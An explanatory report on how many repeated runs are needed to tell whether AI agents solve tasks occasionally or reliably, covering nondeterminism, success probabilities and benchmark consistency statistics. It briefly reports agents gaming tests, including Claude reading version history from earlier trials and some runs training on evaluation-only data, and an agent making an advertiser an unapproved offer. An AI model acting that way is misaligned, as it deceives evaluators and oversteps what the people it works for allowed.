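# How many independent runs are needed to tell occasionally solvable agent tasks from consistently solvable ones

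## What does it mean to solve a task sometimes or reliably?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using software tools, such as a command line or a web browser. Developers measure agents by giving them tasks whose results they can check. Suppose an agent attempts one task five times, starting from the same point each time, and succeeds twice. A tester who stopped after the first attempt would have recorded the task as solved or unsolved, depending on which outcome came first.

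Tasks that an agent solves only sometimes are common. *AOI* (2026), which presents an agent for diagnosing faults in cloud software, gives results for five attempts at each of 86 tasks. The agent solved 14 tasks on all five attempts, 16 on three or four, 27 on one or two, and 29 on none.

### Tasks, runs, configurations and graders

A task is one problem with a fixed starting state and a fixed test of success. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a task to a timed exam. The task consists of a written instruction, a prepared computer environment, a known correct solution, a test that runs after the agent stops, and limits on computing power and time. A tester can change the limits without changing the problem, so it is convenient to treat them as part of the agent's setup.

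A run is one complete attempt at a task. It starts fresh and ends in success or failure. It is also called a trial, sample, episode or attempt. Starting fresh requires removing anything left over from earlier runs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes internal tests in which the company's model Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the version history from previous trials.

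The agent configuration consists of the model, its settings, the software that lets it use tools (often called a harness or scaffold), and the limits on time and cost. People usually name an agent after its model alone. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of research and development tasks in computer science, does this too, but notes that the harness is part of what it measures.

The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether a run succeeded. Many graders produce a score, so someone must choose what score counts as success. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) accepts only the full score of 1.0. *FrontierCS 2* requires every metric to reach its threshold at once, and most runs that beat the human reference solution on final score still missed at least one threshold. A looser rule would have counted many of those runs as successes.

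When a tester repeats a run, the starting state, configuration and grader stay the same. Only things the tester does not control can vary, such as the model's random choice of words. Repeating a task also differs from trying a similar one. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on many versions of the same business operation, each with different records and field values. One agent succeeded in 78.7% of runs but handled all ten versions for only 40.6% of the types of operation. Those figures describe how well the agent copes with changed details, which five runs of a single version would not have shown.

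### The success probability

The success probability, p, is the long-run share of runs in which a given agent configuration solves a given task. Testers can't observe p directly, but if they see c successes in n runs, the natural estimate of p is c/n. For example, two successes in five runs give an estimate of 0.4.

The standard model treats each run as a toss of the same biased coin, which lands on success with probability p. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set it out for agents. For one task, one configuration and one grader, p is a fixed number that is generally unknown, and repetition changes the outcome without changing p. The probability of exactly c successes in n runs then follows the binomial formula:

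P(c of n) = [n! / (c! (n − c)!)] × p^c × (1 − p)^(n − c)

An agent with p = 0.4 has a 35% chance of exactly two successes in five runs. The chance is 20% at p = 0.2 and 13% at p = 0.7. The count in the opening example could therefore come from an agent that usually fails the task or from one that usually solves it.

The model assumes that runs are independent given p. A tester who does not know p can still reasonably expect a higher chance of success on the second run after seeing the first succeed, because that success is evidence of a higher p. The assumption rules out any other connection between runs, such as a leftover file that helps the next attempt.

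The value of p depends on the agent, the task and the grader, and changing any of them can change it, so p doesn't measure the task's difficulty alone. The agent's harness can have a very large effect. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the model Devstral-2 ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified, which ask an agent to fix reported problems in real software. The model solved 63.5% of tasks in an average run with one harness and 34.9% with another. Because the tasks were identical, p must have shifted by nearly 29 percentage points on average, and by more on some tasks.

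Further training can raise or lower p. After retraining, the *AOI* agent succeeded on 11 tasks that it had mostly failed before, but two tasks that it had solved in four of five runs each dropped to none of five. Some of these changes may be due to luck, since there were so few runs before and after retraining.

Whether an agent solves a task can depend on the time limit. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, had hit the limit. Under the standard limit, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's own harness than with a simpler one. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long.

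p depends partly on the grader, so it can change even when the agent does the same work. In one Terminal-Bench task, the test required the agent to leave a database file unchanged byte for byte, which the instructions did not mention. After Buchanan and colleagues fixed this and similar faults, the pass rates of five tasks rose from at most 15% to over 50%, mainly because the old tests had been rejecting valid solutions.

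### From unsolved to reliably solved

The everyday labels correspond to values of p, the probability that the agent solves a task in a single run. If the agent cannot solve the task, p is 0. If it solves the task sometimes, p is above 0 but below the level at which people would call the agent reliable. If it solves the task reliably, p is at or above that level.

The lower boundary is a matter of fact, since p is either zero or not, but the upper boundary depends on the choice of a threshold, r. With r = 0.9, tasks with p = 0.85 and p = 0.001 are both solved sometimes. If r is lowered to 0.8, the first task counts as reliably solved, even though the agent has not changed.

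The threshold for calling a task reliably solved varies across the field. *AOI* counts a task as "consistently solved" only if all five of five runs succeed. Anthropic expects a pass rate of nearly 100% on tests that check whether an agent can still do what it used to do. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* notes that an automation that succeeds four times in five still needs supervision. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government bodies that test AI models, write in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the most capable models solve a simulated network attack "more reliably" when they complete it in six or seven of ten attempts. That is sound as a comparison with a model that managed one in ten, but few companies would call an agent reliable if it got the payroll right six times in ten.

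Requiring p to exceed a threshold is also different from requiring a certain number of successes. An agent with p = 0.8 succeeds in all five of five runs about a third of the time (0.8^5 = 0.33), so five successes don't show that p is above 0.9. The right threshold r depends on how serious a failure is. At a hundred uses a day, an agent fails about twenty times a day if p = 0.8 and about once if p = 0.99.

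### What one outcome can prove

If the grader is correct, a single success proves that p is above 0, since a success would be impossible if p were 0, and a single failure likewise proves that p is below 1. The opening example has two successes and three failures, so it proves both, and further runs cannot change either conclusion.

No finite number of runs can prove that an agent's success probability on a task, p, is exactly 0 or 1. The agent fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which is high for any n if p is small enough. For example, an agent that solves a task once in ten thousand runs on average has about a 90% chance of failing a thousand times in a row. Likewise, an agent that fails once in ten thousand runs on average has about a 90% chance of succeeding a thousand times in a row. A reliability threshold of exactly 1 would therefore be useless, because no number of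 successes could confirm that an agent meets it, though a single failure would rule it out.

In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, the baseline agent failed all eight runs on 83 of 128 tasks. The study calls "never" a "statement about our runs" and notes that a task with p = 0.1 has a 43% chance of going unsolved in eight runs. Modified versions of the agent then made 664 more runs on those 83 tasks, and ten of these runs succeeded, across seven tasks. The study does not attribute these successes to the modifications, since the unmodified agent might have done as well with more runs.

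Knowing what a task requires can sometimes justify setting p to 0 when failed runs alone do not. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes a coding assistant, reports five runs per task on Terminal-Bench 2.0 but skips nine tasks and counts them as failures. Its developers had judged those tasks infeasible after six or more earlier attempts. If a task needs graphics that the test environment does not provide, setting p to 0 is reasonable. Six failures alone are weak evidence for it, because an agent with p = 0.1 fails six times in a row more often than not.

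A pass rate measures an agent's skill only if the grader accepts valid solutions and rejects invalid ones. If an agent passes by exploiting a loophole in the test, the pass doesn't show that it can solve the task. If the test rejects every valid answer, p really is 0, however skilled the agent is. Anthropic advises that a 0% score by a leading model over many trials usually means the task is broken. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined 639 tasks from the production record of a later version of the benchmark. Of these, 125 had no honest pass, and the paper concluded that the pass rate alone cannot distinguish an agent's failure from a faulty task.

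### Why testers run tasks once, and who needs more

Running each task once is still common. Bjarnason and colleagues trace the practice to code generation, where researchers scored models on short, separate answers using pass@1, the probability of success in a single attempt. Agent researchers kept this measure and mostly estimate it from one run per task. *FrontierCS 2*, published in October 2026, runs each of its 12 agents once on each task.

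Cost is the other reason. The *KISS Sorcar* runs cost only $0.90 each on average, but the 28,801 runs behind *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* cost $105,933 in total, or about $3.70 each. Usage limits can also restrict the number of runs before money does. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026), a study of agents on security puzzles, ran its own agents three times on each of 30 puzzles but ran Anthropic's Claude Code only once on each, because the Claude Code subscription allowed about three puzzles a day. At that rate, one run of every puzzle took about ten days, and three would have taken a month.

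Single runs can give a fair average over a large benchmark, but they cannot show whether an agent solves the same tasks each time. A score of 50% could come from an agent that always solves half of the tasks and never the rest, or from one that solves every task half of the time. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) warns that two runs of the same web agent can reach nearly the same total and disagree on many individual tasks. In the *AOI* results, the agent solved exactly three of 13 repair tasks in each of five rounds, which the paper describes as perfectly stable, yet it solved six different tasks at least once over the five rounds. Benchmark builders have to look at the results for each task to learn which tasks are beyond current agents and which are merely unpredictable.

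For people who deploy agents, the failures matter most. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests agents on everyday work in an organization, and its best agent, which runs OpenAI's Astra 6.2, solves 68.2% of tasks in a single run. Of the 94 tasks with three scored runs, it solved 84.0% at least once but only 50.0% all three times. In half of the 32 tasks with mixed results, a failing run did something the task prohibited, such as making an advertiser an offer that nobody had approved. An employer who had seen only the successful run would not have known that the agent could do this.

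People who assess dangerous abilities, by contrast, worry about even occasional success, because an attacker can try again after a failure. UK AISI and CAISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on a simulated attack that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed it in one of ten attempts, and the two bodies concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* had earlier drawn the same conclusion about an Anthropic model from three successes in ten attempts. That model failed to complete a second simulation, built around industrial control systems, but AISI wrote that this did not necessarily show weakness at attacking such systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

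## Why does the same agent succeed in one run and fail in the next?

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it uses the scores to pick one. That token is added to the model's input, and the process repeats. An agent's reasoning and tool calls are both generated this way, so one run can involve many thousands of picks.

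### Random choice of words

Most agents pick tokens at random, favouring those with higher scores. A setting called temperature controls how strongly. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, the probability of picking it is:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer service agent choosing between four actions with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order 64% of the time, passes the case to a human 20% of the time, asks for clarification 14% of the time and refuses the request 2% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance that it looks up the order to 87%, and raising the temperature to 2 cuts that chance to 45%.

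Even a small chance that two runs will diverge at each token adds up over a long text. If two runs had a 99% chance of picking the same token at each step, they would have a 37% chance of matching for 100 tokens (0.99^100 = 0.37).

A formula generates the random numbers from a starting number called a seed. With the same seed, model, software and hardware, a tester can reproduce a run's text exactly. Some commercial providers accept a seed but promise only to try to repeat the output, because the systems behind the service can change.

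### Rounding and server load at temperature 0

Even at temperature 0, when the software always picks the token with the highest score, the same prompt can produce different text because the scores vary slightly between runs.

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server usually processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, this alters the last digits of the token scores, which is enough to change the model's choice when the top two tokens are nearly tied.

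An agent's output can depend on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason commercial models give varying answers at temperature 0. Willison (2025) quotes the argument on his blog and notes that it replaces an older explanation, that answers varied because processor cores finished in an unpredictable order.

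In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of server load. They sent three medical prompts to two small models at temperature 0, with and without a fixed seed, and repeated each of the 12 combinations 20 times. When the server handled one request at a time, the 20 answers were identical in every combination. When it handled other requests at the same time, the answers varied in four of the 12. The effect was mild. Answers to a question about an emergency varied in wording but all recommended the same action, and a prompt that asked only for a number from a patient's notes always got the same answer.

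Longer outputs give rounding more chances to change the result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, all at temperature 0. According to the summary of its results in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy on a mathematics contest varied by up to 9%, and models that reason at length before answering diverged on nearly every problem within about 100 tokens. Higher numerical precision reduces the problem. Thinking Machines wrote software that removes the effect of batch size but makes matrix multiplication about 20% slower. With this software, results can still differ between types of processor.

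These differences can change whether a run passes or fails. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, ran one coding model twice at temperature 0 on 980 tasks. On 113 of them (11.5%), the model passed in one run and failed in the other. Another model, GLM-5, did so on 104 of 820 tasks (12.7%). Two runs miss many of the tasks that a model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, since even a task with a 50% chance of success (p = 0.5) gives two different outcomes only half of the time.

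### Tools, simulated users and graders

The agent's environment can also vary. A web page may have changed since the last run, or a database may have a new entry. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also lists tool errors, slow responses and limits on how often an agent may call a service. Testers can avoid some of this variation by restoring a saved copy of the environment before each run. They can't restore a live website, so p may change from day to day. A fault that affects several runs at once also makes those runs dependent on each other.

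In some benchmarks, another language model plays the user. That model also picks its words at random, so the agent may get a vaguer request in one run or learn an important detail later. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service conversations, and found that the results depended on which model played the user. Runs with different user models are therefore not repeats of the same task.

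A language model grader can also give different verdicts on the same run. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had a model grade the same recorded runs three times, and the overall success rates of two agents varied with standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points. When the full test was repeated three times, with a new environment, simulated user and agent each time, the standard deviations were 1.21 and 0.70 points. The agent settings differed somewhat between the two tests, but the results suggest that the grader can add about as much variation as the agent does.

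### How one word changes the outcome

Once two runs differ by one token, the model reads different text in each, which changes the probabilities of every later token. The difference may only affect phrasing, but if it reaches a tool call, it can change what the agent does. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that asks for active customers in one run and for active and pending customers in another. The tool returns different records, the agent plans its next step from them, and after a few rounds the two runs are working from different information.

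Bjarnason and colleagues measured how early two runs of the same task diverge by finding the first token at which they differ. They ran three models with two harnesses at two temperatures, ten times on each of the 500 SWE-Bench-Verified tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. For DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, on a minimal harness called nano-agent, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at the default temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B on the same harness, it was token 9 and token 32. Runs diverged later at temperature 0, but still typically within the first 1% of the run.

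In one task, the agent must add a method to Paginator, a class in the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. At token 94, one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent then searched a single file. It found the right file but inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax. In the second run, the agent searched a whole directory, read more of the surrounding code, found the right place and solved the task.

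The two runs first differed at token 94, but that difference may not have decided the result. They later differed in many other ways, and the first agent made its mistake only when it edited the file. To measure how much the early wording mattered, a researcher would have to restart the agent many times from each version of token 94 and compare the success rates.

Many differences between runs are harmless. Yagubyan (2026, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*) ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The tools always gave the same response to the same input, so the variation came from the models. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools averaged 0.87 and the inputs to those tools scored 0.69. Part of the gap between the two scores comes from the measure itself, because calling a different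 tool also counts as a mismatch in the inputs.

Agents failed more often on tasks where their choice of tools varied between runs. They succeeded in 90.2% of runs on the tasks with the most consistent tool sequences and in 61.2% on the rest. Consistency in the details did not predict success, since many variations were equivalent, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capital letters. Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences between runs came in the first two steps, which is not very surprising because even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average.

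Details matter more when the agent is writing to a medical record. In the main experiment of Bellibatlu and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model recorded the same blood pressure in three ways across runs with the same setup: as 118/77 under the systolic code, as 118 under the diastolic code, and as 77 under the diastolic code. The code, value or dose differed in at least one run on 28 of the 43 tasks where this model placed any order at temperature 0.7. The benchmark result often stayed the same because the agent failed every run, though in different ways.

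Long tasks give the agent more chances to make a mistake. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on business software and reset it to the same state before each run. On a task that required processing an expense claim in three applications, the model Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 in three runs. The score is the weighted share of checks passed, and only 1.0 counts as solving the task, so recording only success or failure would have shown three identical failures. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 all three times, which looks more like a fixed obstacle.

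Shi and colleagues trace the large swings to early decisions, such as which application to open first or whether to retry a failed step. An agent that spends 50 steps on an unfamiliar form may have too few left to finish. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), which tests agents on questions about a scientific simulator's output, found a similar pattern. In one setup, answers to 59% of the questions changed between right and wrong across repeated runs. The changes were concentrated where the agent had to decide which part of the output to read.

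### What 52 runs of one task reveal

Most studies run many tasks a few times each, but Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran a single task 312 times. They gave agents a working program that predicts flight delays and asked them to improve it. They paired three agents with two models each and ran every pairing 52 times. They scored each finished program by the probability that it ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one, using a million flights that the agents never saw. The original program scored 0.7148.

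All 302 runs that followed the task's rules improved on the original, the weakest by 0.0007. Within a typical pairing, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Comparing two agents on three runs each would have put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Retraining a finished program changed its score by about 0.0002, so nearly all of the variation came from what the agents did. Runs that used more computing time tended to score higher, though this doesn't show that forcing an agent to use more would help.

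Whether an agent appears to solve a task consistently or only occasionally also depends on the pass mark. The agent OpenCode, paired with the model GLM-5.3 Flash, followed the rules and beat the original program in 51 of 52 runs of one task, with a median score of 0.7402 in those 51 runs. It succeeded almost every time if success means beating the original program, but only about half the time if success means scoring at least 0.74.

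Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. One pairing broke them in five of its 52 runs. At that rate, a tester who ran it three times would have had a 74% chance of seeing no violation.

These figures come from a single task on commercial servers, which may have changed during the experiment. They show the variation a customer would see, but not how much of it came from the model's random choices and how much from changes in the service.

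### Why temperature 0 does not replace repeated runs

Bjarnason and colleagues found that agents still varied between runs at temperature 0, so testers cannot rely on that setting and run each task only once. The benchmark scores of their six pairings of model and harness had standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points across ten runs at temperature 0, and no pairing varied less than it had at its default temperature. Qwen3-32B with the R2E-Gym harness solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks, depending on the run.

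More task results change between runs than such a spread suggests, because gains and losses cancel out. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks is 7.5 tasks. If task outcomes are independent, the variance, about 56, is the sum of p(1 − p) over all tasks, where p is the agent's probability of solving a given task. Two runs disagree on a task with probability 2p(1 − p), so they should disagree on about 112 tasks, or 22% of the benchmark.

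Lowering the temperature can still reduce the variation between runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 50 tasks five times each at temperatures of 0.05 and 0.7. With their smaller model, the verdict varied on 5 tasks at 0.05 and 12 at 0.7. With the larger model, it varied on 11 tasks at 0.05 and 21 at 0.7. Their server handled one request at a time, so other users' traffic could not add to the variation, as it can on a commercial service.

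Changing the temperature can also change p. On nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its default temperature but only 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at both. Testing DeepSWE-preview at temperature 0 would badly underestimate the success rate its users get at the default. Some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of 0, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark.

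To estimate p, a tester needs separate runs at the settings people will actually use, with a new seed each time. Suppose an agent solves a task 40% of the time in normal use, but the tester fixes the seed and everything else so that every run is identical. Ten runs will then produce either ten successes or ten failures, depending on the seed, and there is a 40% chance that the agent will look perfectly reliable. Bellibatlu and colleagues likewise note that a fixed seed would have turned their five runs per task into five copies of one run. Fixed seeds are still useful for tracing a fault.

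## How many tasks are solved only some of the time?

To measure how common partial success is, a tester has to run every task many times and count the outcomes for each. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) did this for 18 models in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Each model attempted the same 507 business tasks 20 times, for a total of 10,140 runs per model.

### Twenty runs of 507 business tasks

The benchmark, Thinkingbox, comes from Microsoft and four American universities. It simulates the support desks of five fictional companies: a retailer, a hotel group, a car insurer, a bank and a consultancy. In one task, a newly promoted bank employee asks for write access to an internal tool. The agent has to look up his role, read the bank's policy, ask him for any missing information and change the right records. Another language model plays the employee.

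Before each run, the software resets the company's database. After the run, it compares the database with the one correct final state, and the run fails if any record is wrong, missing or extra. On 30 of the tasks, a model also checks the agent's last message. The opening request never changes, but the simulated user words its later replies differently from run to run, so p here is an average over many possible conversations. Li and colleagues also count technical errors as failures, so a single error can turn 20 successes into 19.

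The table shows how many tasks each model solved in none of its 20 runs and how many it solved in all 20. The rest had mixed results, meaning at least one success and one failure.

| Model | Average success (%) | Never solved | Mixed | Always solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9 | 67 | 358 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2 | 58 | 347 | 102 |
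| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 54 | 415 | 38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3 | 77 | 386 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.3 | 78 | 411 | 18 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7 | 80 | 411 | 16 |
| GLM-5.1 | 33.2 | 153 | 340 | 14 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.9 | 109 | 386 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1 | 222 | 215 | 70 |
| o3-pro | 19.3 | 195 | 308 | 4 |
| Grok-4.3 | 14.4 | 274 | 233 | 0 |
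| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.7 | 359 | 148 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 4.7 | 378 | 129 | 0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.2 | 504 | 3 | 0 |

Across all 18 models, 56% of model-task pairs gave mixed results, with some runs succeeding and others failing. The weakest models have few mixed tasks because they fail almost every task. Among mid-range and top models, the number of mixed tasks varies widely and has little to do with a model's average score.

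GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average, 58.3% and 57.4%. But over 20 runs of each task, Astra had mixed results on 129 tasks, a quarter of the total, while Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408, or four in five.

Astra and Kimi-K3 still have similar averages. Astra solved 231 tasks in every run and succeeded in about half of its runs on the 129 mixed tasks, for an average of about 296 tasks solved per run. Kimi-K3 solved only 68 tasks in every run, but it succeeded in 55% of its runs on 408 mixed tasks, for an average of about 291.

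The choice between Kimi-K3 and Astra depends on whether the user can check the result and try again. A user who can would prefer Kimi-K3, which solved 476 tasks at least once, more than any other model and well above Astra's 360. A user who gets only one attempt and cannot check it would prefer Astra, as long as the work resembles the 231 tasks Astra always solved. Claude Opus 5 has a profile like Astra's, with 160 tasks solved only some of the time, but it solved 41 more tasks than Astra at least once and 10 more every time.

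Astra never solved 147 of the tasks, but broken tasks can't explain most of these failures. Kimi-K3 never solved 31 tasks, so it must have solved at least 116 of those 147 in one or more runs.

A mixed result covers anything from one to 19 successes in 20 runs, so it is a looser label than "sometimes solved". Some of Kimi-K3's 408 mixed tasks may well meet a reliability threshold of 0.9. The paper reports a pass^20 of 17.6% for Kimi-K3, higher than the 13.4% of tasks it always solved, because the formula gives partial credit for tasks solved in almost every run.

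### Similar averages, different consistency

Other benchmarks show the same contrast with fewer runs per task. On *CWE-bench* (2026), where agents repair security flaws in software, GPT-6 Astra solved 44 of 250 tasks in some but not all of four runs. The same was true of 66 tasks for Claude Opus 5.5 and 92 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's average score was 6.6 points below Astra's, but it solved more tasks at least once (184 against 182).

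*GameLogicBench* (2026) tests agents on programming the rules of video games. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2 both averaged 34.7% over three runs, but Kimi-K3 was again less consistent. It solved 36% of the tasks in some runs but not others, compared with 26% for GLM-5.2.

The best agent on *CoworkerBench* had mixed results on 34% of the office tasks, solving them in some runs and failing in others. Across all 20 configurations, the mixed share ranged from 19% to 47%. At their highest reasoning effort, Astra 6 averaged 50% over 100 tasks and had mixed results on 21 of them, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 47% and had mixed results on 47.

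Many failures on tasks that a model solves only some of the time look like lapses. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, with three runs per task, and 31% of model-task pairs gave mixed results. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the required steps left out of a failed run were steps that the model carried out in at least one of its other two runs.

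### The intraclass correlation

Researchers often measure consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task.

Suppose an agent has a success probability of 0.9 on two tasks and 0.1 on two others, so its average success rate is 0.5. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of a single outcome on a randomly chosen task is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each task's success probability is 0.4 from the average, so the variance between tasks is 0.4² = 0.16. The remaining 0.09 is the variance between runs of the same task (0.9 × 0.1). The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance that is between tasks, is therefore 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64.

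If the agent always solved two of the tasks and never solved the others, the value would be 1. If it had a 50% chance on all four, the value would be 0. In general, with m for the average success rate:

ICC = (variance of p between tasks) / [m × (1 − m)]

The standard errors that Li and colleagues publish imply rough values for Thinkingbox of about 0.85 for GPT-6 Astra and just under 0.5 for Kimi-K3.

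*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* proposed using intraclass correlation for agents in December 2025 and tested it with 64 runs per question. On GAIA, a set of questions that call for web searches and other tools, GPT-4o with search had an intraclass correlation of 0.56 on the easiest level, 0.66 on the middle level and 0.30 on the hardest. The values for GPT-5 with search were 0.77, 0.75 and 0.63. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which require the model to combine facts from several documents, eight models and setups ranged from 0.50 to 0.74. GPT-5 with search had the highest accuracy on FRAMES and the lowest intraclass correlation.

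The estimates on GAIA settled after about 8 to 16 runs per question on the two easier levels and about 32 on the hardest. They were too high with only two runs. For instance, GPT-4o's value on the hardest level started at 0.43 and fell to 0.30.

Much of that drift comes from the paper's formula, which uses the spread of the observed question averages as the variance between questions. When there are few runs, luck spreads those averages further apart. With two runs, the formula would turn a true value of 0.56 into about 0.64, and the paper reports 0.65 for GPT-4o on the easiest level. The usual correction subtracts the spread due to luck, so a tester can get a fair estimate from fewer runs per question, provided there are enough questions.

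### How well one run predicts the next

The intraclass correlation and the average success rate m together determine how often a second run repeats the result of the first. For a task picked at random:

P(success after a success) = m + ICC × (1 − m)

P(success after a failure) = m × (1 − ICC)

P(the two runs differ) = 2 × m × (1 − m) × (1 − ICC)

With m = 0.5 and an intraclass correlation of 0.8, the second run succeeds on 90% of the tasks the agent solved the first time and on 10% of those it failed. Repeating the whole benchmark would therefore change the result on only one task in ten. With a correlation of 0.3, the result would change on about one task in three. On Thinkingbox, the formula gives a changed result on about 7% of tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 26% for Kimi-K3.

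Coding agents tend to have high intraclass correlations. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 public records of agents trying to fix reported software problems and found correlations between 0.71 and 0.82 for all four pairings of model and harness. Even so, among 2,946 tasks for which the researchers sampled 11 runs each, 859 (29%) had both successes and failures.

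Srinivasan and colleagues also tested whether the start of a run predicts its outcome. Given the first 20,000 tokens of a successful and a failed run of the same task, their predictors did no better than chance at picking the successful one. Across the whole collection, ranking runs by their task's success rate in other runs placed the successful run higher in about 97% of pairs of one successful and one failed run. But that rate can't distinguish between two runs of the same task, so watching the beginning of a run is no substitute for letting it finish.

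In *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), agents run simulated experiments to work out the equations behind an unfamiliar system. Two of the weaker agents, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, investigated each of 80 systems three times. Later runs succeeded 70% of the time (49 of 70) when the first run had succeeded, and 6% of the time (16 of 250) when it had failed. The measurement noise also changed between runs, so part of the variation may come from the data the agents received.

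A failed run predicted the next run's result better than a successful run did, because these agents failed on most systems in every run. DeepSeek solved 11 of the 80 systems in all three runs, 14 in one or two, and 55 in none. Most of its first-run failures came from the 55 systems it never solved, while many of its first-run successes came from the 14 with mixed results.

For the two strongest agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, first-run failures were less conclusive. Ji and colleagues ran each agent three times on 20 of the systems. Further runs succeeded 34 out of 40 times (85%) when the first run had succeeded, and 12 out of 40 times (30%) when it had failed. Treating a single failure as proof that these agents could not succeed would therefore have been wrong for many of the systems they failed at first.

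Results can have a low intraclass correlation and still rarely change between runs. GPT-4o answered only 6.6% of the hardest GAIA questions correctly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.30. Two of its runs would differ on about 9% of those questions, since both would usually fail. Two GPT-5 runs would differ on about 11% of the easiest questions, despite a higher correlation of 0.77. GPT-4o's low correlation means that after one correct answer, it would get the same question right again only 35% of the time.

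One run isn't enough when the value is high, either. In the example with a value of 0.8, the agent fails 10% of its second attempts at tasks it has already solved. Those failures may be spread thinly over many tasks or concentrated in a few that it solves half the time, and the first run can't show which. This difference matters more than the average to someone choosing tasks to hand over without supervision.

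### What the shares depend on

A model can be consistent on one set of tasks and erratic on another. GPT-6 Astra's intraclass correlation was about 0.85 on Thinkingbox but 0.45 on *Unsatz*, where it was the least consistent of the four agents that Ji and colleagues ran repeatedly. The *Unsatz* figure is uncertain because it comes from only 20 systems, but even with three runs, Astra had mixed results on eight of them.

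Part of the difference comes from how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of its runs on Thinkingbox's retail tasks and 8% on its car insurance tasks. A benchmark that combines the two will give the model a higher intraclass correlation than either would alone, even though the model is no more consistent on any single task.

Task selection also affects the results. *CoworkerBench* accepted 100 of the 3,354 candidate tasks that coding agents generated for it. A task qualified only if at least one of four test models had failed it at least once. This rule removes tasks that all four models solve every time, so the benchmark probably understates how much everyday office work agents do reliably.

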